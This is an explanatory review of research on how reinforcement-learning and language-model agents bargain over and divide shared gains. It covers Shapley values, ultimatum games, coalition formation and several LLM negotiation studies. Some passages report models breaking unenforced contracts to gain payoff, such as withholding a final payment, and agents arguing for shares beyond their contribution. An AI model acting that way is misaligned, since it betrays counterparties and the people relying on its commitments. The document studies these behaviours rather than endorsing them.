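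Bargaining power can also depend on something as arbitrary as where an agent starts. In a version of Team Patches with two patches, the researchers varied the starting position of the agent with the highest weight from the edge of a patch to ten squares away, while the others started fairly near one. When the strongest agent started close, it could begin negotiating early and demand a large share. When it started further away, its share dropped significantly, even though its weight and Shapley value stayed the same, because the weaker agents had time to form a team without it.

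Whether such a division is fair depends on what should count toward an agent's share. A share of 8 may seem a reasonable return if A is indispensable because its owner paid for a costly skill, but it looks like luck if A merely started nearest the apples. The Shapley value is the same in both cases because it depends only on what each group can earn. It leaves out private costs unless the designer subtracts them first.

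Averages can also hide inequality within a single game. If all five agents have a weight of 6, any three can form a team. Each agent may average 20% of the reward over many games, but whenever three agents divide it, the other two get nothing. An equal split among all five would give each agent 20% in every game.

### How equal division can evolve

Much simpler learners can arrive at equal shares without any idea of fairness. Game theorists often study this with the Nash demand game, in which two players each demand a share of a total. If the demands fit within the total, both players get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly the total is an equilibrium. For example, if one player always demands 9 of 12, the other's best reply is to demand 3.

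In 1993 the economist Peyton Young modelled two populations that play this game repeatedly. Each player makes the best reply to a sample of the other population's past demands, but occasionally makes a random mistake. When mistakes are rare, in the long run the populations spend almost all their time at one convention. If both have the same preferences and draw samples of the same size, that convention is the equal split.

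A player with a large share has more to lose from a failed deal. Suppose the convention is 9 and 3, and some players on the poorer side demand 4 by mistake. If a fraction p of the demands that a richer player samples are 4, insisting on 9 yields 9(1 − p) on average, while asking for 8 always yields 8. Conceding is therefore better once p exceeds 1/9. A player who usually gets 3 would concede a unit only if more than 1/3 of the demands it sampled were 10. Mistakes therefore push the convention towards equality more easily than away from it.

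Memory also affects the outcome, because a player that looks at more past bargains needs to see more mistakes before it gives way. In one example, two populations have the same preferences and the same outside option of zero, and differ only in how many past demands they sample. If one samples 18 and the other samples 9, the long-run division of 12 is 8 for the first and 4 for the second.

The split that bargainers settle on also depends on the kind of mistakes they make. In Young's model, players are equally likely to make any mistake, however much it lowers their payoff. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* reports experiments in which people's departures from the best reply depended on the payoffs and were intentionally biased toward conventions that favored them. With mistakes of this kind, the egalitarian solution is the most likely long-run convention.

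The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a single population in which successful demands spread. Equal demands take over from most starting points, but the population can also get stuck in an unequal mix. Suppose half the players demand 4 of the 12 and half demand 8. Players who demand 4 always get it, while those who demand 8 get it half the time and otherwise get nothing, so both groups average 4. A newcomer who demands 6 reaches a deal only with players who demand 4 and averages 3, so equal demands don't spread. The mix is also inefficient, because players would average 6 if they all demanded 6.

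Skyrms's remedy was to let players meet others who make the same demand more often than chance would. Suppose a fraction r of each player's meetings are of this kind and the rest are random. Once the mix of modest and greedy players has adjusted, both still average 4, but a newcomer that demands 6 averages 3 + 6r. Fair demands therefore spread once r exceeds 1/6. Critics questioned whether such matching is realistic, since greedy players have an incentive to avoid each other and look for modest ones.

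Both models rely on symmetry. Young's populations end up with equal shares only if they are alike, and Skyrms's players all come from one population. Neither result implies that a harvester with an outside option of 7 and a cleaner with an outside option of 1 would move towards shares of 6 each.

### Reinforcement learners in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game has no such symmetry. A proposer offers a division, and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In theory, the proposer can keep almost the whole gain, but in experiments most offers are between 40% and 50%, and responders often reject offers below 20%.

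Older explanations of this behaviour assume that people imitate successful neighbours. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), fairness in these models arises with help from factors such as spatial structure, noise, reputation or empathy, but reinforcement learners can become fair without them.

In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two such learners to play the game repeatedly. The proposer could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the total, and the responder chose one of the same numbers as the least it would accept. Each remembered only the previous round's offer and threshold, and maximised its own long-term reward. When the agents were patient and learned slowly, about 85% of choices were for the equal split and nearly all the rest for the low offer.

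The agents reached this result in two stages. First, they abandoned combinations that led to no deal, along with overly generous offers. Then, in pairs where the proposer offered 0.3 and the responder accepted it, the responder sometimes tried a threshold of 0.5. Some proposers raised their offer, and the pair settled on equal shares. Others did not, and the responder went back to accepting 0.3. Pairs rarely changed after settling on either split.

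Refusing a low offer to get a better one is worthwhile only for a patient responder. If the proposer gives way after one refusal, the responder loses 0.3 once and then gains 0.2 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later gains are worth 0.2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 1.8 at the time of the refusal. With a discount factor of 0.1, they are worth only about 0.02. In the simulations, short-sighted agents settled on the low offer. Agents that quickly overwrote their past experience also failed to keep a stable equal split, even when patient.

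Zheng and colleagues found similar results when the agents took turns proposing, took roles at random, or kept the same role throughout, so symmetric roles are unnecessary. The responder does need an ongoing relationship with the proposer, because refusing an offer is pointless if the proposer will never face the consequences. In a single take-it-or-leave-it game, the usual prediction still applies.

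The result is hard to generalize because proposers had only a few offers to choose from. A proposer that gave up on 0.3 could only move to 0.5 or higher, so the researchers in effect chose the compromise. Agents chose the low offer about as often as the equal split when the researchers raised it to 0.45, but chose the equal split almost every time when the low offer was 0.1. This suggests that responders resist large inequalities and tolerate small ones, but it does not show that learners would settle on exactly one half if they had many possible offers.

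Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, then gave both agents a bonus whenever their payoffs were equal. This reward shaping meant the agents were no longer purely self-interested. As the bonus's weight increased, proposers came to offer half nearly every time. But at a moderate weight, many responders lowered their acceptance threshold to 0.3, because the proposer now had its own reason to offer half. A selfish proposer could easily exploit such a responder.

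### Agents that learn different norms

The learners in these experiments adapted to each other during training. If two companies train their agents separately, each agent may learn a reasonable way to share and still fail to reach a deal. Suppose the harvester has learned to expect an equal split of the surplus and asks for 9, while the cleaner has learned to expect an equal split of the total and asks for 6. Each claim is fair by the rule that agent learned, but together they add up to 15, and only 12 is available.

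Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. They tested it with LOLA agents and with a variant of tit-for-tat that follows the best joint plan by a chosen measure of welfare and punishes a partner that departs from it. Some of these agents maximised the total reward, while others also penalised inequality. After training, they paired agents that had not trained together.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coins game, separately trained agents usually still cooperated, because there is only one obvious way to cooperate. In a repeated version of the game with two plans, and a version of Coins in which cooperation benefits one player more, agents did slightly worse with strangers who used the same measure of welfare than with the partners they had trained with, and much worse with strangers who used a different measure.

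In the unequal Coins game, players can collect some coins only by acting together, and these coins give one player more than the other. An agent that dislikes inequality considers it fair for the player who gets less to take an extra coin occasionally. An agent that maximises the total may treat this as defection and punish it, even though its partner is trying to be fair.

Choosing a split is easier in symmetric games. If one plan paid the two players 3 and 2 and the other paid them 2 and 3, a fair coin toss between the plans would give each player 2.5 on average, which would be optimal under every impartial measure of welfare. These measures favor different splits when the players' positions differ, which is also when one player is most likely to reject an equal split.

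As a remedy, the researchers gave an agent a list of acceptable norms. If its partner seemed to be following another norm on the list, the agent picked a norm from the list again at random instead of punishing the partner. Agents with lists reached agreement unless their lists had no norm in common.

A stubborn agent can exploit this flexibility. In the game with two plans, the second player gets 1 under the first plan and 2 under the second. If it insists on the second plan, a flexible partner will eventually accept and get 2 instead of 4. Each owner therefore has a reason to shorten its agent's list. If both do so, the agents may end up with nothing. Stastny and colleagues also assumed that the agents know each other's rewards, and they wrote the lists by hand. An equal split that the owners announce in advance avoids the problem, provided they agree on what to split equally.

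### A surplus that nobody negotiated

Agents can also divide a gain without exchanging offers. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, simulated automated and human-driven cars on a 1,000-metre, three-lane ring road. The automated cars learned when to change lanes, and were rewarded for their own speed, minus a penalty for each lane change. The human-driven cars followed fixed rules.

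An automated car could follow another automated car more closely than a human driver would, so driving in groups freed road space. The learners formed such groups and mostly kept to certain lanes. Maximum traffic flow rose by 90 to 130 vehicles per hour per lane, depending on the proportion of automated cars.

The researchers measured who benefited by fitting a bargaining model to the simulated speeds. In the model, the surplus is the road space left over once each type of car has enough to match its speed in fully mixed traffic. The best fit gave 64.84% of the surplus to the human-driven cars and 35.16% to the automated cars, whose close following had created it. In an earlier study of real traffic, the same research group estimated that cars took 81% of a similar surplus and trucks 19%.

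Chen and colleagues suggest that people in automated cars may care less about speed because they can work or relax on the way. The learners' reward did not include that benefit, so it cannot explain the simulated split. The penalty for changing lanes is a more likely cause. The automated cars changed lanes less often than before, while human-driven cars changed lanes more often and could use the gaps.

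The study is limited evidence about bargaining because only one side learned, all the automated cars used the same network, and the percentages come from a model fitted afterwards. It is also unclear whether both groups gained in every scenario. The researchers counted a scenario as a success if neither group's average speed fell by more than 4%, and all 12 scenarios qualified only with that allowance.

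### Whether the full group forms

A sharing rule can also affect whether all players join one group. In *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), Heitzig studies players that can sign and cancel binding agreements over many periods. His main example is countries that link their carbon markets, first in small blocs and then perhaps in one global market. An agreement needs the consent of everyone it covers, and its members divide the surplus it creates relative to the situation without it.

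This way of measuring the surplus can reward latecomers. In one of Heitzig's examples, four firms can form a cartel. The least efficient firm earns 2.28 per period when nobody cooperates and would earn 4.31 if all four signed together. If the other three sign first, it earns 4.33 while it stays outside and 4.97 once it joins, so it prefers to wait. The full cartel still forms within two steps, but the delay reduces the group's total reward and gives the last firm a larger share.

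Heitzig proved that an agreement covering all players lasts once they reach it. Any player who would want to break it up afterwards could have taken a similar step just before signing, and so would not have signed. Whether players always reach such an agreement is harder to settle, but they do if there are only three of them, if they care little about the future, or if every player prefers any agreement covering everyone to any smaller arrangement.

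Patience makes the problem harder when the members divide the surplus period by period. Suppose full cooperation would add 4 to the group's reward in each period. One more period of delay then lowers the group's discounted average reward per period by 2 if the discount factor is 0.5, but by only 0.04 if it is 0.99. Patient players therefore lose almost nothing by holding out for a better division. Heitzig points out that automated negotiators would have the same effect, because the time between offers would shrink from years to seconds.

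If the members instead divide the surplus in long-term rewards, including the agreement's likely consequences, joining the full group improves every member's long-term position, and patience helps. If each agreement also leaves its members jointly no worse off in the long term, a group of n players reaches full cooperation within n − 1 steps. Heitzig did not prove that such a rule always has a consistent solution, since the payments depend on the players' expectations, which in turn depend on the payments.

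The analysis assumes that players can transfer any amount of reward and correctly predict how the process will unfold, which learners would have to discover by experience. Even for players with perfect foresight, Heitzig leaves open whether period-by-period sharing can prevent the full group from ever forming. He rules out endless cycles of agreements that follow a fixed schedule, but not cycles with random steps. In a numerical search over several hundred versions of each of two economic models, every equilibrium he found ended with the full group.

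## Language models that negotiate the split themselves

The reinforcement learners in earlier sections had to learn a sharing rule's value by trial and error, sometimes over hundreds of thousands of games. Before playing a round, a language model can propose that any player who defects must pay 2 to the other player, and the other agents can work out the consequences from the wording. They can also object, make counter-offers and vote.

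Language models also pick up ideas of fairness from the text they trained on. According to studies reviewed in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), models reject low offers in the ultimatum game, as people do, unless instructed to act as pure maximisers. *Fair Like Us?* (2026), however, found that models apply stricter thresholds than people when judging whether a division is acceptable, and more strongly prefer divisions in which nobody would rather have someone else's share. Neither larger models nor better reasoning reliably closed the gap.

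A model might therefore offer an equal split because its training text describes equal splits as fair, even if a self-interested agent would ask for more. Most of the experiments below deal with this by telling each model to maximise its own reward.

### Proposing a contract and voting on it

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return.

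In the contract condition, each player first writes a contract that sets payments between the players for particular actions. The players then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the one with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. They decide whether to accept the winning contract, then play the game. Only one contract can take effect, which avoids some of the problems that arise when several agents make binding promises at once.

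The other conditions give players different reasons to cooperate. Under repetition, they have an 80% chance after each round of meeting the same partner again. Under reputation, they change partners but see what each new partner did before. A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it, and it can be designed to cooperate only if the others delegate too. Players propose and vote on mediators as they do on contracts.

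The table shows average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Condition | Average, all models equally common | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the partners' own partners also shown | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
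| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users keep switching to models that earn more. It starts with equal numbers of all six models. In each of 1,000 steps, models that earn more than the current average become more common and those that earn less become rarer. The models themselves don't change. Without a mechanism, selection favours defectors, and average earnings fall almost to zero. With contracts, exploiting others is no longer profitable, so models that sign workable contracts and cooperate take over.

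A model's success can depend on who else is playing. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest score at the start and the second-lowest at the end. Averaged over all four games, scores under contracts ranged from 0.45 for GPT-4o to 1.14 for Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. Since payments only move points between players, no group can average more than 1, so a model can score above 1 only if a partner scores below 1. Tewolde and colleagues attribute Claude's low score of 0.56 to its sometimes being too nice to models that occasionally defected. Its score rose to 0.80 once those models had become rare.

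One good proposal is often enough, because the players can vote for it whoever wrote it. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. The trust game was harder. If the first player invests, the second can share the return, so that each gets 10, or keep all 20 and leave the investor with 0. A contract has to charge the second player more than 10 for keeping everything. Only 50% to 67% of most models' contracts for this game made cooperation stable, compared with 83% of Claude's.

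These results are strong evidence that self-interested language models can agree on efficient rules, but little evidence about whether they can agree on fair ones. In all four games, full cooperation already gives every player the same payoff, so a contract only has to deter defection and never has to divide an unequal gain. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned a dislike of inequality. An equal split of the total would also have made full cooperation an equilibrium in all four games, but the study did not include one for comparison.

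### Compromises that never reach a vote

A vote can only choose among the proposals that someone makes. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, studied games in which a single agent controls the ballot. Three copies of a model each represented a group and tried to get the best payoff for it. One representative asked for a plan, another chose the only plan to put to a vote, and all three voted. One game had these payoffs:

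| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |

The vote had to be unanimous, and the requesting group voted no because it would have lost 9. Everyone then got the no-agreement payoffs, although two of the plans would have made all three groups better off.

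Across 60 such games with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, the representative whose group stood to lose always asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. The proposer offered one in only 6 games. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31 of 60. Choosing at random would have produced such a plan half the time. Across both sets of games, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed the other 83.

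In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority voting, and each of those 15 left one group worse off than no agreement. Only 2 passed under unanimous voting, and both benefited everyone. Requiring unanimity thus enforces the participation condition, but it can prevent agreement if the proposer misjudges what the others will accept.

Transfers could have removed the conflict in the game above. The plan that failed had the highest total. If it had included a payment of 10 from the proposer to the requesting group, the three groups would have received 67, 43 and 71. All three would have gained, and the proposer would have done better than under either compromise.

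### How the form of a contract shapes the split

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* divides the stakes unequally between the players and lets them write more of the terms. Two agents, Red and Blue, play its test game, CT-Bench, on a four-by-four board. Each tries to get from one corner to the opposite one and gives up a chip of the matching colour for each square it enters. Red has red chips and Blue has blue ones. A player that reaches its goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. Otherwise it earns nothing.

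On the asymmetric boards, Red can reach the goal alone but Blue needs at least one red chip. Suppose Red has a direct path and Blue needs exactly one red chip. Each player starts with 16 chips and needs six moves, so without help Red earns 20 + 10 × 5 = 70 and Blue earns 0. If Red uses a chip to cover one of Blue's moves, Red gets 65 and Blue gets 75. Helping leaves Red 5 worse off, so a self-interested Red should ask for compensation.

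The researchers compared two main kinds of enforceable contract. In a points contract, each player can promise to give the other up to 20 of its final points when it finishes. In a moves contract, the players list which squares each will pay for on the other's behalf. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each played against a copy of themselves.

On the asymmetric boards, 39% of the points contracts gave points to only one side, compared with 74% for the two Qwen models. The moves contracts were more balanced, and in 49% of them each player agreed to pay for the same number of squares. Compared with games without contracts, moves contracts raised Blue's average reward by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's.

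A contract that looks equal can therefore give the whole gain to one side. In the example, if each player pays for one of the other's moves, both end up with 70. Red gains nothing, and it breaks even only if it changes its route to use the square Blue has promised to pay for. If it keeps its own path, it gets 65. The researchers suggest that models may have missed such opportunities because finding them required considering the contract and a new route together.

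By the same reasoning, a one-sided contract isn't necessarily unfair. If Blue pays Red 20 points for the chip, Red ends up with 85 and Blue with 55. An equal split of the surplus would give Red even more, 105 to Blue's 35, because Red could have earned 70 alone. The models seem to have aimed for equality in whatever unit the contract used. When the unit was squares, they often agreed on the same number each, although a square was worth far more to Blue than to Red.

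Bargaining tactics mattered too. On asymmetric boards with points contracts, Red secured an average of 7.4 more points than it gave away when it made take-it-or-leave-it demands. Haiku appealed to fairness in 74% of its contract negotiations, compared with 39% for the other models. It accepted 67% of contracts, against an average of 86% across all models.

The wording of an agreement can also affect efficiency. In one version of the moves contract, a judge model reread the whole negotiation at each turn to decide what the players had agreed. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in only 46% of these games, compared with 61% of games without a contract and 79% of games where a program enforced a precise list of squares. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but models whose contract was interpreted by the judge were more likely to refuse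 further trades they still needed, saying the contract already covered them.

### Dividing credit by a rule in the prompt

Designers can also tell the models which idea of fairness to use. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent two sets of prompts. During the task, the agent estimates what the group could achieve together, decides whether its planned action helps or harms the others, and asks for or offers payment accordingly. After the task, it calculates the group's total reward and its own contribution, uses a function to estimate its Shapley value, and negotiates a share on that basis.

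In two-agent Escape Room, each agent's Shapley value is 4.5, the same as an equal split. DeepSeek-V3 agents never solved the game without negotiation, and solved it only occasionally with ordinary negotiation. With the prompts for use during the task, they cooperated, but the first agent to reach an agreement often got too much. With both sets of prompts, their payoffs came close to 4.5 each.

The formula printed for the second set of prompts is cruder than the Shapley value because it uses only what the group would lose if the agent left, rather than averaging the agent's contribution over all subgroups. In Escape Room, the group would lose the full reward of 9 if either agent left, so both could claim 9, for a total of twice the reward. In larger tasks, the agents therefore can't settle the split by calculation alone.

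In a second game, four heroes fought a monster. An attack earned a hero 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attention earned only 0.5. A winning team also shared a reward of up to 100, depending on how quickly it won and how many heroes survived. Groups that negotiated without the special prompts gave too little support and did not do enough damage to win in any of the nine reported runs. Groups with both sets of prompts did enough damage in eight of nine.

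The prompts had a much smaller effect on the division of the reward. Hua and colleagues compared each hero's negotiated share with a target based on the Shapley value. The gap averaged 2.4 percentage points across the 12 reported shares with only the first set of prompts, and 1.0 with both. Giving each hero 25% would have missed the targets by an average of 2.0 points. The full method improved on an equal split by only about one percentage point because the heroes' contributions were already similar.

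Contributions differed more in a simulated software company. In one project, the agent playing the programmer asked for 40% of the reward, the chief product officer for 25% and the chief executive for 20%. They settled on 35%, 20% and 5%, respectively. The researchers compared these shares with a measure of contribution based on code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. Four of the six roles received shares within the measured range, but the product officer's 20% exceeded its upper limit of 16.3%. In another project, the technology officer received 25%, although its upper limit was 11.7%. Agents can evidently get more than they contributed by arguing well for their own importance.

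In all of these tests, the designers chose the Shapley value as the standard, and the agents only estimated and argued about the numbers. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes training agents on Shapley values, calculated by replaying a team's work with some agents replaced by a fixed baseline. An agent whose presence lowers the team's score would receive a negative reward. The paper sets out the theory and reports no experiments.

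A Shapley division can also fail the participation condition. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested pairs of unequal language models on 32 tasks. In one pair, GPT-5 had a Shapley value of 0.668 but scored 0.932 alone. On most tasks, the pairs did worse than their stronger member alone. In such cases, no division of the joint reward can satisfy both agents, and the stronger one should work alone.

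### Contracts without enforcement

In the contract experiments so far, a program made the agreed payments. Real agents may have to keep their promises voluntarily. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three more recent models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. A customer and a supplier negotiated a contract for regular deliveries, then carried it out over 11 weeks with nothing forcing either side to comply. During that time, prices could change and goods could spoil.

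The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15.1% of the contracts left one party worse off than they would have been with no deal. Most of these contracts came when supply was very unpredictable. A simple rule that starts with a high demand and gradually lowers it generally produced better contracts.

The researchers then had each model carry out a set of standard contracts with a partner that complied as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol did so most often as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. This raised its average payoff by about 6% compared with a customer that fulfilled the contract. Making contracts easier to fulfil didn't reduce the rate of breaches, but telling the models not to break a contract first, or that they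 would deal with the same partner again, lowered it to between 2.8% and 13.1%. A self-interested agent therefore can't rely much on a split negotiated in words unless something enforces it.

### Markets of agents

Market experiments show who gains when agents differ in ability. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each of whom had a $100 budget. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

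In two parallel markets, each person had an equal chance of being represented by the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet people rated the deals about equally fair (4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides). Of 28 people who had a different model in each market, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

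These prices reflect the models' skill at bargaining, which has little to do with what either owner contributed. People who get a worse deal because their agent is weaker may not notice, so their satisfaction is a poor test of whether a division is fair.

Simulated markets give mixed results on the other tests. In *Diagon* (2026), agents that could hire each other produced 1.58 times as much surplus per completed task as agents that worked alone, with less wealth inequality. But for mediocre work, payment was only weakly related to quality, and 14% of adequate work was underpaid. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that some agents kept trading even when they would have earned more by leaving. Agents that do this can't protect their owners from a bad rule.

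### Whether negotiating in words is learning

Language models have more freedom over the rule than most agents in earlier sections, which could usually choose only a number. But a model that writes a good contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma may be repeating a solution from its training data. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this familiarity is one reason their models did best in that game. The models' weights also stay fixed while they negotiate, so one group's experience doesn't help the next.

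Agents can still improve a rule within a single negotiation. In the hardest version of Hua and colleagues' monster game, one hero's share rose from 22% after one round of bargaining to 27% after three, almost exactly its target. But the designers had supplied the standard the heroes were moving towards. Selection between models, as in Tewolde and colleagues' simulation, is closer to learning from reward, but it can only choose among existing models. The six models in that simulation and those in CT-Bench all date from 2025 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 might write better contracts, or find more ways to exploit a partner.

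A clearer case of learning is to train a model on the results of its own negotiations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a version of Qwen3-30B to buy products from another language model. If the two agreed on a price, the buyer's reward was

(its budget − the price) / (its budget − the seller's cost),

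which is its share of the surplus. It got 0 if they failed to agree, and a penalty for offering more than its budget. An equal split would have earned it 0.5.

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, and for a while many negotiations ended without a deal. It then raised its offers a little, and finally learned to make low offers while persuading the seller to keep talking. In one test with a $56 budget, the trained buyer opened at $10 and settled at $30, while the untrained model paid the full $56. Training raised the buyer's share of the surplus on completed deals from 24% to 84%, and the deal rate from 73% to 92%. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning got 44% of the surplus without special training.

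The model's share of the gain thus rose past an equal split without settling there, and the model ended up taking most of the gain. Against a stronger seller, GPT-5.4, taking more also reduced efficiency. The trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.41 but completed only 75% of deals, while GPT-5.4 as a buyer earned 0.18 and completed 91%.

Other work supports the idea that training an agent on its own reward can erode the fairness it learned from text. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites evidence that fairness in language-model bargaining comes from pretraining, and that training to maximise reward made agents' divisions less symmetric in a negotiation game. Training methods often reward an agent's own gain. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), for example, also rewards a model for its own share of the surplus.

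In Liu and colleagues' experiment, however, only the buyer learned. A seller trained in the same way would have had reason to refuse low offers, as the patient responders did in the ultimatum game. The experiment shows how a learner treats a partner that can't adapt, but not which split two trained negotiators would reach.
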